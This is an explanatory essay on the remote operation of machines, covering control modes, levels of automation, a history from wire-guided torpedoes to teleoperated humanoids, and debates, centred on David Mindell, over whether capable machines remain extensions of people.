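# Remote operation, robotic surrogates and the claim that machines remain extensions of people

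## What it means to run a machine from a distance

Remote operation means running a machine from somewhere else. Pilots on the ground fly drones, crews on ships send tethered vehicles down to repair oil platforms, and drivers on Earth write programs for rovers on Mars. The distance can also be short. Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms for nuclear laboratories, and the people operating the arms stood just behind a shielding wall.

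Remotely operated machines differ in how much they do unaided. Some copy the movement of an operator's hand, while others find their own way to a destination the operator sets. The more a machine does without help, the less obvious it is who is acting, and engineers and philosophers disagree about the answer. Most of the terms used in that debate come from control engineering.

### The control loop

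The operator is the person who controls, directs or advises the machine while it works. The operator sees what is happening at the far end, decides what to do and sends a command. The machine moves, its sensors register the result, and a communication link carries the readings back to the operator, who decides again. Engineers call this a loop because each command depends on the result of the one before. If the readings stop coming back, the operator can still send commands but can no longer see and correct mistakes.

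Latency is the delay before an event at one end of the link between operator and machine registers at the other. An operator who moves a joystick therefore has to wait for the round trip before seeing the effect. Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova point out in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* that even small delays can make a machine oscillate.

An onboard computer can read the sensors and adjust the motors many times a second without sending anything over the link. There are then two control loops, a fast one inside the machine and a slow one through the operator. The modes of control differ mainly in how much of the work the fast loop handles.

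### One door under four arrangements

Suppose an operator at a desk wants to move a robot into a room in another building. The robot has wheels, a camera, an arm and a gripper, and it is standing at the room's closed door. Someone or something has to decide whether to open the door, find the handle, and decide how to grip and turn it, how hard to pull and when to stop. "Decide" here means only to select one of several actions. Whether a computer that does this also decides in a fuller sense is part of the dispute.

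In **teleoperation**, a person directly controls a machine from a distance, deciding its movements from moment to moment. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer whose definitions most of the field uses, wrote of "direct and continuous control". To open the door, the operator finds the handle on the screen, steers the gripper to it, closes the gripper, turns the wrist, pulls, and backs the robot away as the door swings. The operator decides each step, and the computer only converts joystick positions into motor currents.

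Some writers use "teleoperation" more broadly. Goodrich and colleagues describe "offline teleoperation", in which a therapist or teacher programs a robot's gestures between sessions for use in the next one. This is not teleoperation in the narrow sense, because nobody is choosing the gestures as the robot makes them.

**Shared control** combines the person's commands and the machine's corrections during the same movement. To open a door, the operator pushes the joystick roughly towards the handle, and the computer, which has located the handle in the camera image, adjusts the path so that the gripper arrives square to it. When the operator pulls, the computer caps the force to protect the hinges. The operator decides to open the door and sets the direction and pace, while the computer controls the last few centimetres of the approach and the maximum pull.

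In *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human–computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) compare shared control to riding a horse. On a familiar route the rider keeps a loose rein and the horse picks its footing; when the horse goes wrong, the rider shortens the rein and guides it closely. They also distinguish four levels at which control can pass between person and machine, so a person can control one level closely and leave another to the machine. For a robot going through a door, the strategic level is choosing the room, the tactical level is choosing to go through this door, the operational level is keeping clear of the frame, and the execution level is moving each joint.

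Sharing control with a machine differs from trading control, in which the person hands over a whole task and later takes it back, as a driver does with a car that parks itself.

In **supervisory control**, a person and a computer largely trade control. The person sets goals and limits, and the computer runs the fast control loop on the machine. To open a door, for example, the operator marks it on the screen, selects "open", sets a maximum force and starts the routine. The operator makes those decisions, while the computer determines where the handle is, how the arm approaches it and whether the latch has released. The operator watches and can take over.

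Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, an early system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and a computer-controlled arm handled the well-defined parts. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position. The program then had the arm grip the nut, make half a turn and pull. If the force sensor read above a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator chose the nut and wrote the test for whether it was off, while the computer determined the number of turns by applying that test.

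In **remote assistance**, a person advises a machine that keeps control of its own movement. Here the robot is already delivering a parcel and opens doors as it goes, but its software cannot classify a paper notice taped over this door's handle. The robot stops and sends a picture with a request for help. The operator reads the notice and answers that the door is safe to use, or that the robot should go round. The operator decides only that point, and the computer determines the rest, including how to open the door and whether the way is clear. Robotaxi companies use this arrangement. It borders on supervisory control, and sufficiently detailed advice is hard to tell from an order. The usual difference is that a supervisor starts the exchange by assigning a job, while a remote assistant answers a request from a machine that already has one.

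### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms concerns a single point, whether the machine can complete an action without a person.

- With a human in the loop, it cannot. The robot locates the handle and plans the pull, but the arm stays still until the operator presses "approve". The operator decides whether the door opens, and the computer decides how.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The robot opens the door as soon as it gets there. The computer decides both whether and how, and the operator decides only whether to interfere.
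- With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to step in. The computer makes every decision at the door. The last human decision was to send the robot out.

Some modes of control can fit more than one of these terms. Teleoperation always puts the operator in the loop. Supervisory control puts the operator in the loop if each action needs approval, and on the loop if it doesn't. A robot with remote assistance may run for an hour with nobody watching, then wait for a person to reply before it takes one particular action.

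The best-known official use of the terms is in American weapons policy. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, a human is on the loop when operators can monitor a weapon and halt its attack, and out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The service's *Defense Primer* (2020) describes a human in the loop as one whose weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. That category includes "fire and forget" missiles, so a person can be in the loop by choosing the target even though nobody steers the missile after launch. According to the text of the primer published by USNI News, the categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on the weapon's sophistication.

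A person assigned to supervise a machine may have little control over it in practice. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that supervision of some weapons with a human on the loop is so limited that they are in effect out-of-the-loop weapons, and it counted them as fully autonomous. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator who has watched a robot open several hundred doors correctly still has a stop button, but may not be looking when the robot makes a mistake.

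### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

Three positions are too few to describe most real systems. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in their MIT technical report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The middle column below follows the version of the scale that Hornbæk and colleagues teach, and the right-hand column applies it to the door.

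| Level | What the computer does | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision | The operator finds the handle and works the arm |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every way into the room |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The screen lists the two ways that the arm can manage |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "pull the lever" |
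| 5 | Carries out an action if the person approves | The arm moves after the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | A countdown runs, and the arm moves unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The door opens and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The door opens, and the operator learns of it only by asking |
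| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only if the software rates the event as worth one |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The door opens whatever the operator does |

Levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to a human in the loop, and level 6 to a human on the loop. Level 7 is harder to place, because a message that arrives after the action helps only if the operator can still undo it. From level 8 upwards, the person is out of the loop for most purposes. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than a one-level difference would normally be, because the door now opens if the operator does nothing, instead of staying shut.

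Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replied that he and Verplank never meant it to. A more damaging objection is that a single number doesn't show which function has become automatic. Suppose two robots both wait for approval before they touch the door. The first finds the handle, works out from the hinges which way the door swings, and plans the pull. The second sends plain video, and its operator has to work all of that out before pressing the same button. Both robots fit the description of level 5, but their operators do very different jobs, and the first operator may be approving a judgement they have no way to check.

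Sheridan himself helped to repair the scale in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the door example, these are pointing the camera, recognising the handle and which way the door swings, choosing to pull rather than look for another way in, and moving the arm. A designer can automate the first two almost completely and leave the third to a person. The level can also vary within a single function. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground. A system that recommends a manoeuvre the pilot may ignore is at level 4, and one that takes control when the pilot fails to act is somewhere between 5 and 8.

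They also note that deciding differs from analysis because a system that chooses between actions has to contain assumptions, explicit or not, about costs and values. Software that pulls harder on a stiff door risks breaking the hinge to avoid delivering a parcel late. Whether somebody chose that trade-off deliberately or nobody noticed it, the operator who presses "approve" is relying on it.

A single scale from 1 to 10 also wrongly suggests that the more a machine does, the less control the person has. With power steering, the car supplies most of the force, and the driver has better control of the wheels.

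### Telepresence and surrogates

So far the operator has been someone who decides and sends commands. Two more terms describe what the operator experiences and what people at the machine's location encounter.

Telepresence is the operator's sense of being at the remote place, produced by sight, sound and touch sent back from it. It differs from situation awareness, which is knowing enough about the remote scene to act well in it. A drone pilot with a good map and numerical readings may have good situation awareness without feeling present in the sky. Telepresence also does not depend on fine control, since a person in a headset may feel vividly present in a room where the robot's arm barely works.

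A surrogate, or avatar, is a robot or virtual figure through which a person acts and others interact with that person. MeBot, which Goodrich and colleagues review, is a small humanoid surrogate that sits in a conference room and reproduces the facial expressions and gestures of a person who is elsewhere, so that the others in the room can respond to them. An arm that handles radioactive samples in an empty cell is teleoperated, but it is not a surrogate, because nobody interacts with the operator through it.

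The operator of a humanoid robot has to map its form and movements onto their own body, and Sheridan called such a robot a "physical alter ego". Goodrich and colleagues add that the operator has to project intentions and feelings into the robot's gestures, and that people at both ends react emotionally to the result. A gesture can also go wrong because a bystander may read a meaning into it that the operator never intended.

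### Three views of the operator

On the extension view, even highly capable machines remain instruments of the people who build, direct and oversee them. A robot that opens a door unaided still serves a purpose people gave it, so the act belongs to them.

On the presence view, the operator of a good surrogate is, for practical purposes, at the remote place and acting in person. The quality of the link matters most, meaning how faithfully the remote body follows the operator and how much of the remote place the operator can perceive.

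On the temporary-stage view, human operators do the work that software cannot yet do, and this work is shrinking and will eventually disappear as machines become able to operate without them.

At level 1 of the scale, all three views agree that the operator opened the door. They differ at higher levels, where the machine does more of the deciding, on whether the person is still the one who acts.

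## How remote operation developed, from radio-controlled boats to humanoid robots

### Torpedoes on wires

The Whitehead, the best-known torpedo of the 1870s, kept to the heading its crew had set and missed if the target turned. In 1877 Louis Brennan, an Irish-born engineer in Melbourne, patented a torpedo that a person on shore could steer all the way to the target. Turner (2014), in *Louis Brennan (1852-1932)*, calls it the first practical guided weapon.

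A steam winch on shore pulled two wires off two drums inside the torpedo. Each drum turned a propeller, so pulling the wires backwards drove the torpedo forwards. When the helmsman turned a wheel, one wire ran faster than the other, and a mechanism in the torpedo used the difference to move the rudders. The torpedo kept its own depth using a valve that sensed water pressure. Engineers would now call this shared control, because the helmsman steered while the machine controlled depth.

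The operator could follow the torpedo only by sight. The Spectator reported on a trial in 1890 in which the torpedo seemed to head too far astern of an old coal ship under tow, then turned sharply and sank it within a minute. The torpedo carried a flagstaff so that somebody on shore could see it, which the magazine considered a defect because the enemy might see the flagstaff too. Turner describes a mast lamp that was visible only from behind.

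Remote steering suited vessels built to explode, since nobody could ride in them. British forts adopted one such weapon, the Brennan torpedo, in the 1880s. The crew at Cliffe Fort, on the Thames, won a 1906 competition with six hits from twelve shots, and five of its six misses were by less than 30 metres. No fort fired a Brennan torpedo in war, and the stations had closed by 1911, after better guns took over coastal defence.

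The Admiralty thought the torpedo unsuitable for ships. *Controlled Torpedoes*, an 1892 article in *The Engineer*, said that a main objection to such weapons was that their trailing wires could hamper the ship controlling them.

### Tesla's boat

In 1898, at Madison Square Garden in New York, Nikola Tesla showed a steel boat about four feet long that was controlled by radio instead of wires. According to PBS's *A Revolutionary Demonstration*, the patent examiners doubted his claims until they saw a working model. In the patent he received that November, *Method of and Apparatus for Controlling Mechanism of Moving Vessels or Vehicles*, Tesla wrote that a cable limited a vessel's range, speed and turning, and kept the operator in one spot.

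His radio link carried only one kind of signal, a pulse. Each pulse made a small cylinder of metal grains conduct electricity, which closed a circuit and let a clockwork mechanism advance a switch by one step. The steps repeated in a fixed order: rudder to port, rudder still, rudder to starboard, rudder still. The clockwork also turned the cylinder end over end, which reset the grains for the next pulse. To move the rudder further to port after stopping it, the operator had to pass through the starboard step too quickly for the steering motor to respond.

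The boat sent nothing back by radio, so the operator had to watch it, helped by brightly painted posts in daylight and by lamps at night, which also gave a rough idea of the rudder's position. Tesla claimed that the mechanism was reliable enough to use "without even seeing the vessel", but an operator who did that would have known which commands he had sent and not whether the boat had run aground. The boat had almost no automatic controls. A set of contacts cut the steering motor when the rudder had turned too far, and similar contacts could stop the propeller.

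Tesla proposed using radio-controlled boats as lifeboats and to carry mail, explore places people could not reach and hunt whales. He expected them to be most valuable in war, because he thought their destructiveness would bring permanent peace. The American military turned the invention down.

### "Waldo"

Tesla and Brennan steered vehicles remotely, while Robert Heinlein's 1942 story "Waldo" is about remotely operated hands. Its hero has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and lives in orbit, where he is weightless. He works through mechanical hands that copy the movements of his own, some much bigger and stronger than human hands and others small enough for microscopic work. He watches the mechanical hands on screens, and they make no decisions.

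Heinlein later traced the idea to a 1918 magazine article about a man with the same disease who had built levers to make the most of his strength. The machines in the story make up for their operator's physical weakness, whereas most later ones let people work in dangerous or distant places. Engineers still adopted "waldo" as a name for remote manipulators.

### Goertz's mechanical arms

Nuclear laboratories soon needed hands of this kind. Their workers handled highly radioactive material from outside a hot cell, a sealed and shielded chamber. Goertz's patent *Remote-control manipulator* (1953, filed in 1949) describes an experimenter behind a protective wall who watches the work in mirrors or through a shielded window.

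Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, began his talk *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* with what a hand has to do. An object can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, and the hand also has to grip it, so a general-purpose manipulator needs seven motions. In the late 1940s Argonne built an electric manipulator with a separate switch for each motion. It could carry loads, but operators worked slowly, by trial and error. The control for twisting the tongs was especially confusing, because its direction reversed when the tongs swung to the opposite side.

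Goertz replaced the switches with a second arm on the operator's side of the wall. He called this arm the master and the one in the cell the slave, and remarked that "the whole system becomes the slave of the human operator". An Argonne report, *Master-Slave Manipulator*, describes the first complete machine of this type known to its authors.

Metal tapes and cables joined a handle on the operator's side to tongs in the cell. When the operator moved the handle, the tapes moved the tongs the same way. When the tongs met a bench and stopped, the tapes stopped too, and the operator felt the handle resist. The arm needed no force sensor because the tapes that carried movement into the cell also carried resistance back out. Goertz called this property "bilateral", meaning that a push at either end produced a reaction at the other.

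Force mattered because, in Goertz's words, manipulation is "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". An arm that does not yield on contact can push against an object with its full force. To turn a crank, for example, the hand has to follow the crank's circular path, and a stiff arm that departs from that path strains the crank or itself. An arm that yields lets the operator feel the path and follow it.

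Goertz estimated that the master-slave arm was about ten times as fast as the switch-controlled one for most laboratory jobs within its reach and strength. But an Air Force laboratory found that jobs still took roughly six to ten times as long with his Model 8 manipulator as with bare hands. Goertz thought even that result overstated the manipulator's performance, because the testers had chosen only jobs it could do.

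The operator saw the real scene through glass or in mirrors and felt much of what the tongs touched. The machine decided nothing.

### From tapes to motors

A mechanical linkage keeps the operator next to the wall it passes through. Goertz wanted to free the far arm from the linkage, so he gave each joint a motor on the operator's arm and another on the far arm, and connected the two electrically. A sensor detected any difference in position between them. If the operator pushed the handle ahead of the tongs, an amplifier drove the tongs forwards to close the gap and drove the handle back against the operator's hand. If an obstacle stopped the tongs, the gap stayed open and the operator kept feeling the push.

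Only a cable now joined the two arms, so the remote arm could go on a moving base. The operator could also change how heavy the load felt. NASA's *Improved Electromechanical Master-Slave Manipulator* (1968) describes a later version, by Goertz and colleagues, that could lift 50 pounds and let the operator feel all, half or a fifth of the load. Ducar's *A Control System for the Fermilab Master-Slave Servo Manipulator* (1977) describes electronics that automatically increased the force multiplication as the load grew.

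This made Goertz's machine less sensitive and more complicated. The motors added inertia and some friction, and if the electrical connection was too springy, brief forces such as a light knock became hard to detect. Brakes in the gearboxes needed regular adjustment, and the early amplifiers used vacuum tubes. Cost was another obstacle. General Electric built a two-armed machine called Handyman, with electrically controlled hydraulic actuators, that was dexterous enough to light a match. According to *1958-9 – GE Handyman*, a page on a robot history site, plans to develop it further ended because it was expensive and its force feedback required bulky, complex electronics.

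With the arms separated, Goertz's team found that operators had no trouble when the far arms were higher, lower or further to one side than the handles. But when the angles differed by about 30 degrees, operators worked much more slowly and made the wrong movement first, then corrected it. They could still feel contact, so they did not necessarily hit things harder.

Once force could be transmitted over a cable, the main limit on an operator's distance from the machine was the need to see the work. NASA recommended a television camera that turned with the operator's head. Surgical robots and the entries in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a robotic surrogate contest that ended in 2022, also link an operator's hands to distant mechanical ones.

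### Under the sea

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so engineers still used cables to control underwater vehicles after Tesla had steered a boat by radio. The US Navy built CURV, a tethered vehicle with cameras, sonar and a claw, to recover test torpedoes from the seabed. In 1966 an American bomber broke up in a collision over Palomares, in Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs fell into the Mediterranean. CURV helped to raise the bomb from a depth of nearly 900 metres.

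The operators, on a ship, watched television pictures and sonar readings as they steered the vehicle and worked the claw themselves. On later undersea vehicles, a computer holds depth and heading, so the pilot can concentrate on the arm.

The Navy also sent a small crewed submarine, *Alvin*, to Palomares. Its crew found the bomb on the seabed, but the first attempt to lift it failed when a line broke. CURV then became tangled in the bomb's parachute, an accident that could have killed the crew of a submarine. The ship's crew hauled up the vehicle, parachute and bomb together.

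### Driving on the Moon

*Spacemen Get Long Reach with Remote-Control Aids*, a magazine article from the era of the Moon landings, lists heat, pressure, radioactivity, vacuum and distance as reasons to work through machines. The Soviet Union had a further reason, because the rocket meant to take its cosmonauts to the Moon had failed on both of its launches by November 1970, when the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1 landed there.

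A crew of five drove the rover from a control station in Crimea. They saw still television pictures, several seconds apart, along with readings of the rover's tilt and condition. A radio signal took about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so the rover might have moved by the time the driver reacted to a picture. The crew chose the route, turns and stops, but the rover could stop itself if it tilted too far.

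Lunokhod 1 covered about 10 kilometres in ten months. Lunokhod 2, which landed in 1973, covered about 39 kilometres in four months. The second rover had an extra camera, mounted higher, and sent pictures more often. The better view probably explains part of the improvement, although the drivers were also more experienced.

### Robots on the web

In 1994 two universities put robots on the web for the public to use. Ken Goldberg's team at the University of Southern California let visitors blow sand aside with compressed air to uncover buried objects. About three weeks later Kenneth Taylor, at the University of Western Australia, put an industrial robot arm online that visitors could use to move blocks around a table.

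Visitors to the Australian robot saw still pictures. They entered a position for the arm on a web page, waited, and looked at new pictures to see the result. This was a form of supervisory control, in which the visitor set a small goal, the arm's next position, and the computer worked out how to move the joints and ran the fast control loop.

The operators worked remotely because they lived all over the world, not because either room was dangerous. The researchers wanted anyone with a browser to be able to use the machine.

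### Armed drones

The American Predator drone began as a surveillance aircraft. In October 2001, crews in the United States used armed Predators to fire missiles in Afghanistan, controlling them by satellite from thousands of miles away. Tesla had imagined remotely controlled weapons, but his operator would have been within sight or radio range of the boat.

A pilot and a sensor operator sat at a ground station with maps, instrument readings and daylight or infrared video. Crews compared the view to looking through a drinking straw, and they did not feel the aircraft move. The autopilot could hold altitude and follow a route, but people chose the targets and fired the missiles. If the link failed, the autopilot could fly a route the crew had stored in advance.

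Landing by hand over the satellite link was unsafe because of the delay, so a second crew near the runway handled take-off and landing. Later military drones can land automatically.

Keeping the crew at home removed the risk that an enemy would kill or capture them. It also allowed much longer flights, since a Predator could stay up for about a day while crews on the ground changed shifts. Despite the distance, what the crews saw affected them, and psychologists have since studied the effects.

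### Headsets and sensor suits

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned its first deliveries for 2026. NEO does some chores by itself. For chores it has not learned, the owner can let a company employee wearing a headset operate it remotely. Late in 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree showed its G1 humanoid copying the movements of a person in a full-body motion-capture suit.

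The operator of such a robot usually sees through its cameras and moves its arms by moving their own. Many of these systems transmit little or no sense of touch, so the operator may feel less than Goertz's operators felt through metal tapes. But the robot's software does more than Goertz's arm did. It keeps the robot balanced, adjusts its steps and adapts the operator's movements to a body with different proportions. The operator and the software share control of the same movement, and no operator is involved when NEO does a chore it has learned.

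A person could safely load the dishwasher in the kitchen, but operating a robot remotely lets one employee work in houses in different cities on the same day. The owner doesn't have to let a stranger into the house, although the operator can still see the kitchen. The company also gets recordings to train the robot with.

### A march or a mix

This history can be read as a steady shift of control from human operators to software, with each generation of machines needing its operators less. It can also be read as one in which engineers keep adding new modes of control, and the old ones stay in use wherever they suit the work. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who argues that machines remain extensions of people, favours the second reading.

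Later machines sometimes gave people more control than earlier ones. Nobody could steer the Whitehead torpedo after launch, but an operator could steer Brennan's later torpedo by wire. Brennan's torpedo kept its own depth, while Goertz's manipulator arms, some seventy years later, left every movement to the operator. Goertz improved on switches by linking the machine's movements more closely to those of the operator's hand. An operator in a motion-capture suit in 2025 does much the same job as Goertz's operators did, but with a more capable machine. Cables remained in use after radio was introduced because radio does not work well underwater.

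The shift from human to machine control is easier to see in particular tasks than in whole machines. Machines took over depth-keeping in torpedoes and undersea vehicles, altitude control in drones and balance in humanoids. Software took over drone landing from crews beside the runway. Designers did not later routinely return any of these tasks to the operator. The tasks left to people were mostly choosing goals and handling unfamiliar objects.

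The selection of cases also favours the mix of hand control and automation, because a history of remote operation leaves out machines once they no longer need an operator. These examples therefore cannot show that hand control will survive everywhere, but they do show that machines can take over one task after another and still leave an operator with work to do. Whether that continues depends largely on how well machines can handle unfamiliar objects, which a household robot meets every day.

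## The view that capable machines remain extensions of people

On the extension view, a machine that works unaided for long periods still carries out a purpose people gave it. Philosophers first made this kind of argument about simple tools, and historians and computer scientists later applied it to robots.

### Tools as organs

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp developed the idea after years on the Texas frontier. His *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877) described the axe as a projection of the arm, the lens as a projection of the eye and the telegraph as a projection of the nervous system. He thought people "unconsciously transfer form, function and the normal proportions of their body" to the things they make (translated by Brey, 2000).

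Goertz's master-slave manipulator fits this theory well because it reproduces the motions of a human arm and hand, but a wheel fits badly because no part of the body turns on an axle.

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, whose work shows Kapp's influence according to *Operations of Culture*, avoided that difficulty. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he looked at what a technology does rather than its shape. The wheel extends the foot because it carries people about as the foot does, only faster, and electric communication extends the nervous system because both carry signals.

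Kapp and McLuhan described what technology does for people in general. Remote operation raises the narrower question of when a particular robot counts as part of its operator.

### Clark and Chalmers's test

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed a test for thinking that happens partly outside the head. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to position it.

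Clark and Chalmers then imagined a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would say that a player using the implant was thinking. The button that makes the computer rotate the shapes does the same job, so they concluded that its location outside the skull is no reason to exclude it. In general, they argued, a process is part of someone's thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened inside the head.

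Clark and Chalmers applied the rule to memory as well. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They argued that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as a person with a good memory would. They counted the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily, and trusts what he wrote. They did not claim that his conscious experience extends into the notebook.

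An operator using Goertz's arm passes this kind of test. The operator and the arm affect each other continuously, and the operator can't do the job without it. An occasional broken link would not matter much, because the brain also stops doing some of its work during sleep.

The argument weakens as the machine does more by itself. A robot that crosses a building alone may not communicate with its operator on the way. Clark and Chalmers distinguished things that act "in the loop" from things "dangling at the other end of a long causal chain". A designer's intentions, fixed years before the robot sets out, look much more like the second kind. Their argument therefore supports the extension view well for closely controlled machines but only weakly for highly capable ones.

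Some philosophers reject this view even for Otto and his notebook. Gertler points out that the dispute is about where the self ends, so it is not only about words. The question matters more for a robot, because if the robot were part of its operator's self, the operator could be said to open doors while asleep.

### Mindell's argument from history

David Mindell, who worked on undersea robots before he became a historian, bases his argument on how machines have been used in practice. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he said in an interview for MIT News' *Robots and us*. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) covers the deep ocean, spaceflight, aviation and military drones, where people have depended on robots or automation for decades.

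In a talk at Google that year, Mindell described three ideas he considers myths. The myth of linear progress is that machines pass in order from hands-on control, through remote operation, to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one, whereas automation usually changes a job and often makes it more complex. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own; Mindell calls a machine that operates independently of human direction "a useless machine".

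Mindell's best-known case is the Apollo programme. Its engineers at first imagined an interface with two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home, but the crews ended up with a detailed set of instruments and controls. During the first landing, in 1969, Neil Armstrong saw that the spacecraft was heading for a crater. Mindell found that Armstrong then changed the computer's mode, rather than switching it off and landing by hand as in the popular story. Until then, the computer had been steering towards a landing point that Armstrong could adjust. Afterwards he controlled the spacecraft's orientation with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch in his left, and the computer turned these inputs into engine commands.

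Soviet spacecraft of the period used simpler, analogue computers and left their crews less to do, while the Americans used their more advanced computer to give the crew more control. Mindell's ideal is a system whose level of automation the operator can raise or lower as conditions change. He calls this a "perfect five", after the middle of the ten-level scale of automation, but he does not mean Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, at which the computer acts once a person approves.

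Apollo is good evidence that computing power and human control can increase together, but weaker evidence that a landing needs a person, since NASA's uncrewed Surveyor 1 had landed itself on the Moon in 1966. The astronauts had also pressed for a larger role. Space shuttle commanders later declined to use an automatic landing system and flew by joystick, following cues that the same system generated. In cases like these, people may have kept control partly because pilots wanted it.

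Mindell's undersea case avoids that problem, because the engineers who limited the machines' autonomy had originally wanted them to be autonomous. When he joined the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the late 1980s, he and his colleagues expected tethered robots to replace crewed submarines, and autonomous robots to replace tethered ones. The autonomous vehicles they built at first left the ship, surveyed the seabed along straight lines and came back. Engineers then added acoustic links, because even a little communication made the vehicles more useful.

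A younger engineer there, James Kinsey, planned to have a vehicle follow faint traces in the water to hot springs on the seabed. He came to doubt the plan because the software would depend on assumptions about the ocean that might be wrong in a new place, where scientists on the ship could see more. The scientists would also struggle to supervise the vehicle. If it suddenly headed south-west, they could not tell whether it had found something or broken down.

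Woods Hole now has vehicles that work with or without a tether, and the crewed submarine *Alvin* now uses software that engineers first wrote for autonomous vehicles. Crewed, tethered and autonomous vehicles have become more alike instead of one type replacing another. But part of Kinsey's difficulty was that his software couldn't interpret its surroundings well enough, and better software could reduce that difficulty. The owners would still want to know where an expensive vehicle is.

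### What Mindell predicted about driverless cars

In 2015 Google was developing a car with no steering wheel. Hathaway's review, also called *Our Robots, Ourselves*, reports that Mindell suspected Google had removed the wheel because it is so hard to hand control back to an inattentive driver. Mindell thought the company had avoided a difficult problem by taking on one that might be impossible to solve.

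According to MIT News, his central forecast was that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful, for technical and social reasons. Such a car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, have perfectly up-to-date maps and avoid all software glitches. People would also be uncomfortable handing control to "a big, opaque corporation".

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that he expected fully autonomous vehicles in niche settings with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for older people. He said there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer. At Google, he said it was "very hard to picture" a fully autonomous car without a red stop button or some other way to intervene, and he had trouble imagining a passenger asleep in the back on a highway. WBUR's *Why The Future Of Driverless Cars Is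 Not So Driverless* (2015) attributed to him the stronger claim that humans will always be necessary.

A member of the Google audience asked whether the perfect five would still apply in 20 years. Mindell thought it would, because systems with lives at stake had ended up there for 50 years, but he added that he could be wrong. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, who had not yet read the book, offered to bet him at two-to-one odds that before 2030 manufacturers would be making more than 10,000 cars a year that could drive themselves without human help under set conditions.

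Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It operates in about a dozen American cities (McDowell, 2026). City streets are not a niche of the kind Mindell described, so that forecast was wrong. He also underestimated how many people would ride in such a car. His forecast about the most successful model remains open, because far more cars on the road help a driver than replace one, and he did not say how he would measure success.

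Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told The Michigan Engineer in *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025) that a car either needs a human driver behind the wheel or does not, and added, "Everything else is nuance." Mindell examines that nuance, asking where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. Removing the driver answers only part of this, because Waymo's cars can still send employees requests for advice.

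Mindell's later statements are more cautious. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he said that autonomous machines had made enormous progress in moving through physical environments but were only beginning to move through human ones. He also said that the history of technology "does not predict the future".

In an interview that Soonish (2025) recorded in May 2025 and released that October, he said the roughly 15-year "odyssey" of driverless cars showed that progress is slower with "stuff that can kill you". He noted that American regulators had certified no autonomous aircraft larger than a drone. He did not revisit his forecast about which model would succeed, and he conceded that engineers might find better ways to prove that AI is safe. His point about slow progress differs from his 2015 objection that full autonomy was the wrong goal.

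### Tools, teammates and property

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is more concerned with what designers should build. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he replaces the single scale of automation with separate measures of automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both, as a phone camera does. Its software sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaky hand, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, checks the picture and retakes it if necessary.

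Shneiderman wants designers to build powerful tools rather than artificial teammates. He thinks that designers who aim for a teammate copy human traits and neglect what machines can offer instead, such as unusual sensors and information-rich displays. He also thinks they make it less clear who is responsible. He calls remotely operated devices "tele-bots" to emphasize the operator's role.

Machines that propose actions are difficult cases for this view. Mindell worked on an autonomous cargo helicopter whose software chose its own landing spot. Marines told his team that they would be terrified to have a large uncrewed helicopter bearing down on them, so the engineers let a Marine on the ground, with 15 minutes' training, reject the spot, send the helicopter away or make it circle. The Marine and the helicopter had about a minute to agree on a place. This resembles a negotiation between colleagues,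 but the engineers made it work by keeping the helicopter's behaviour simple and predictable, which favours Shneiderman's position. A more conversational design might have served the Marines better, but only a comparison of the two designs could show whether it would.

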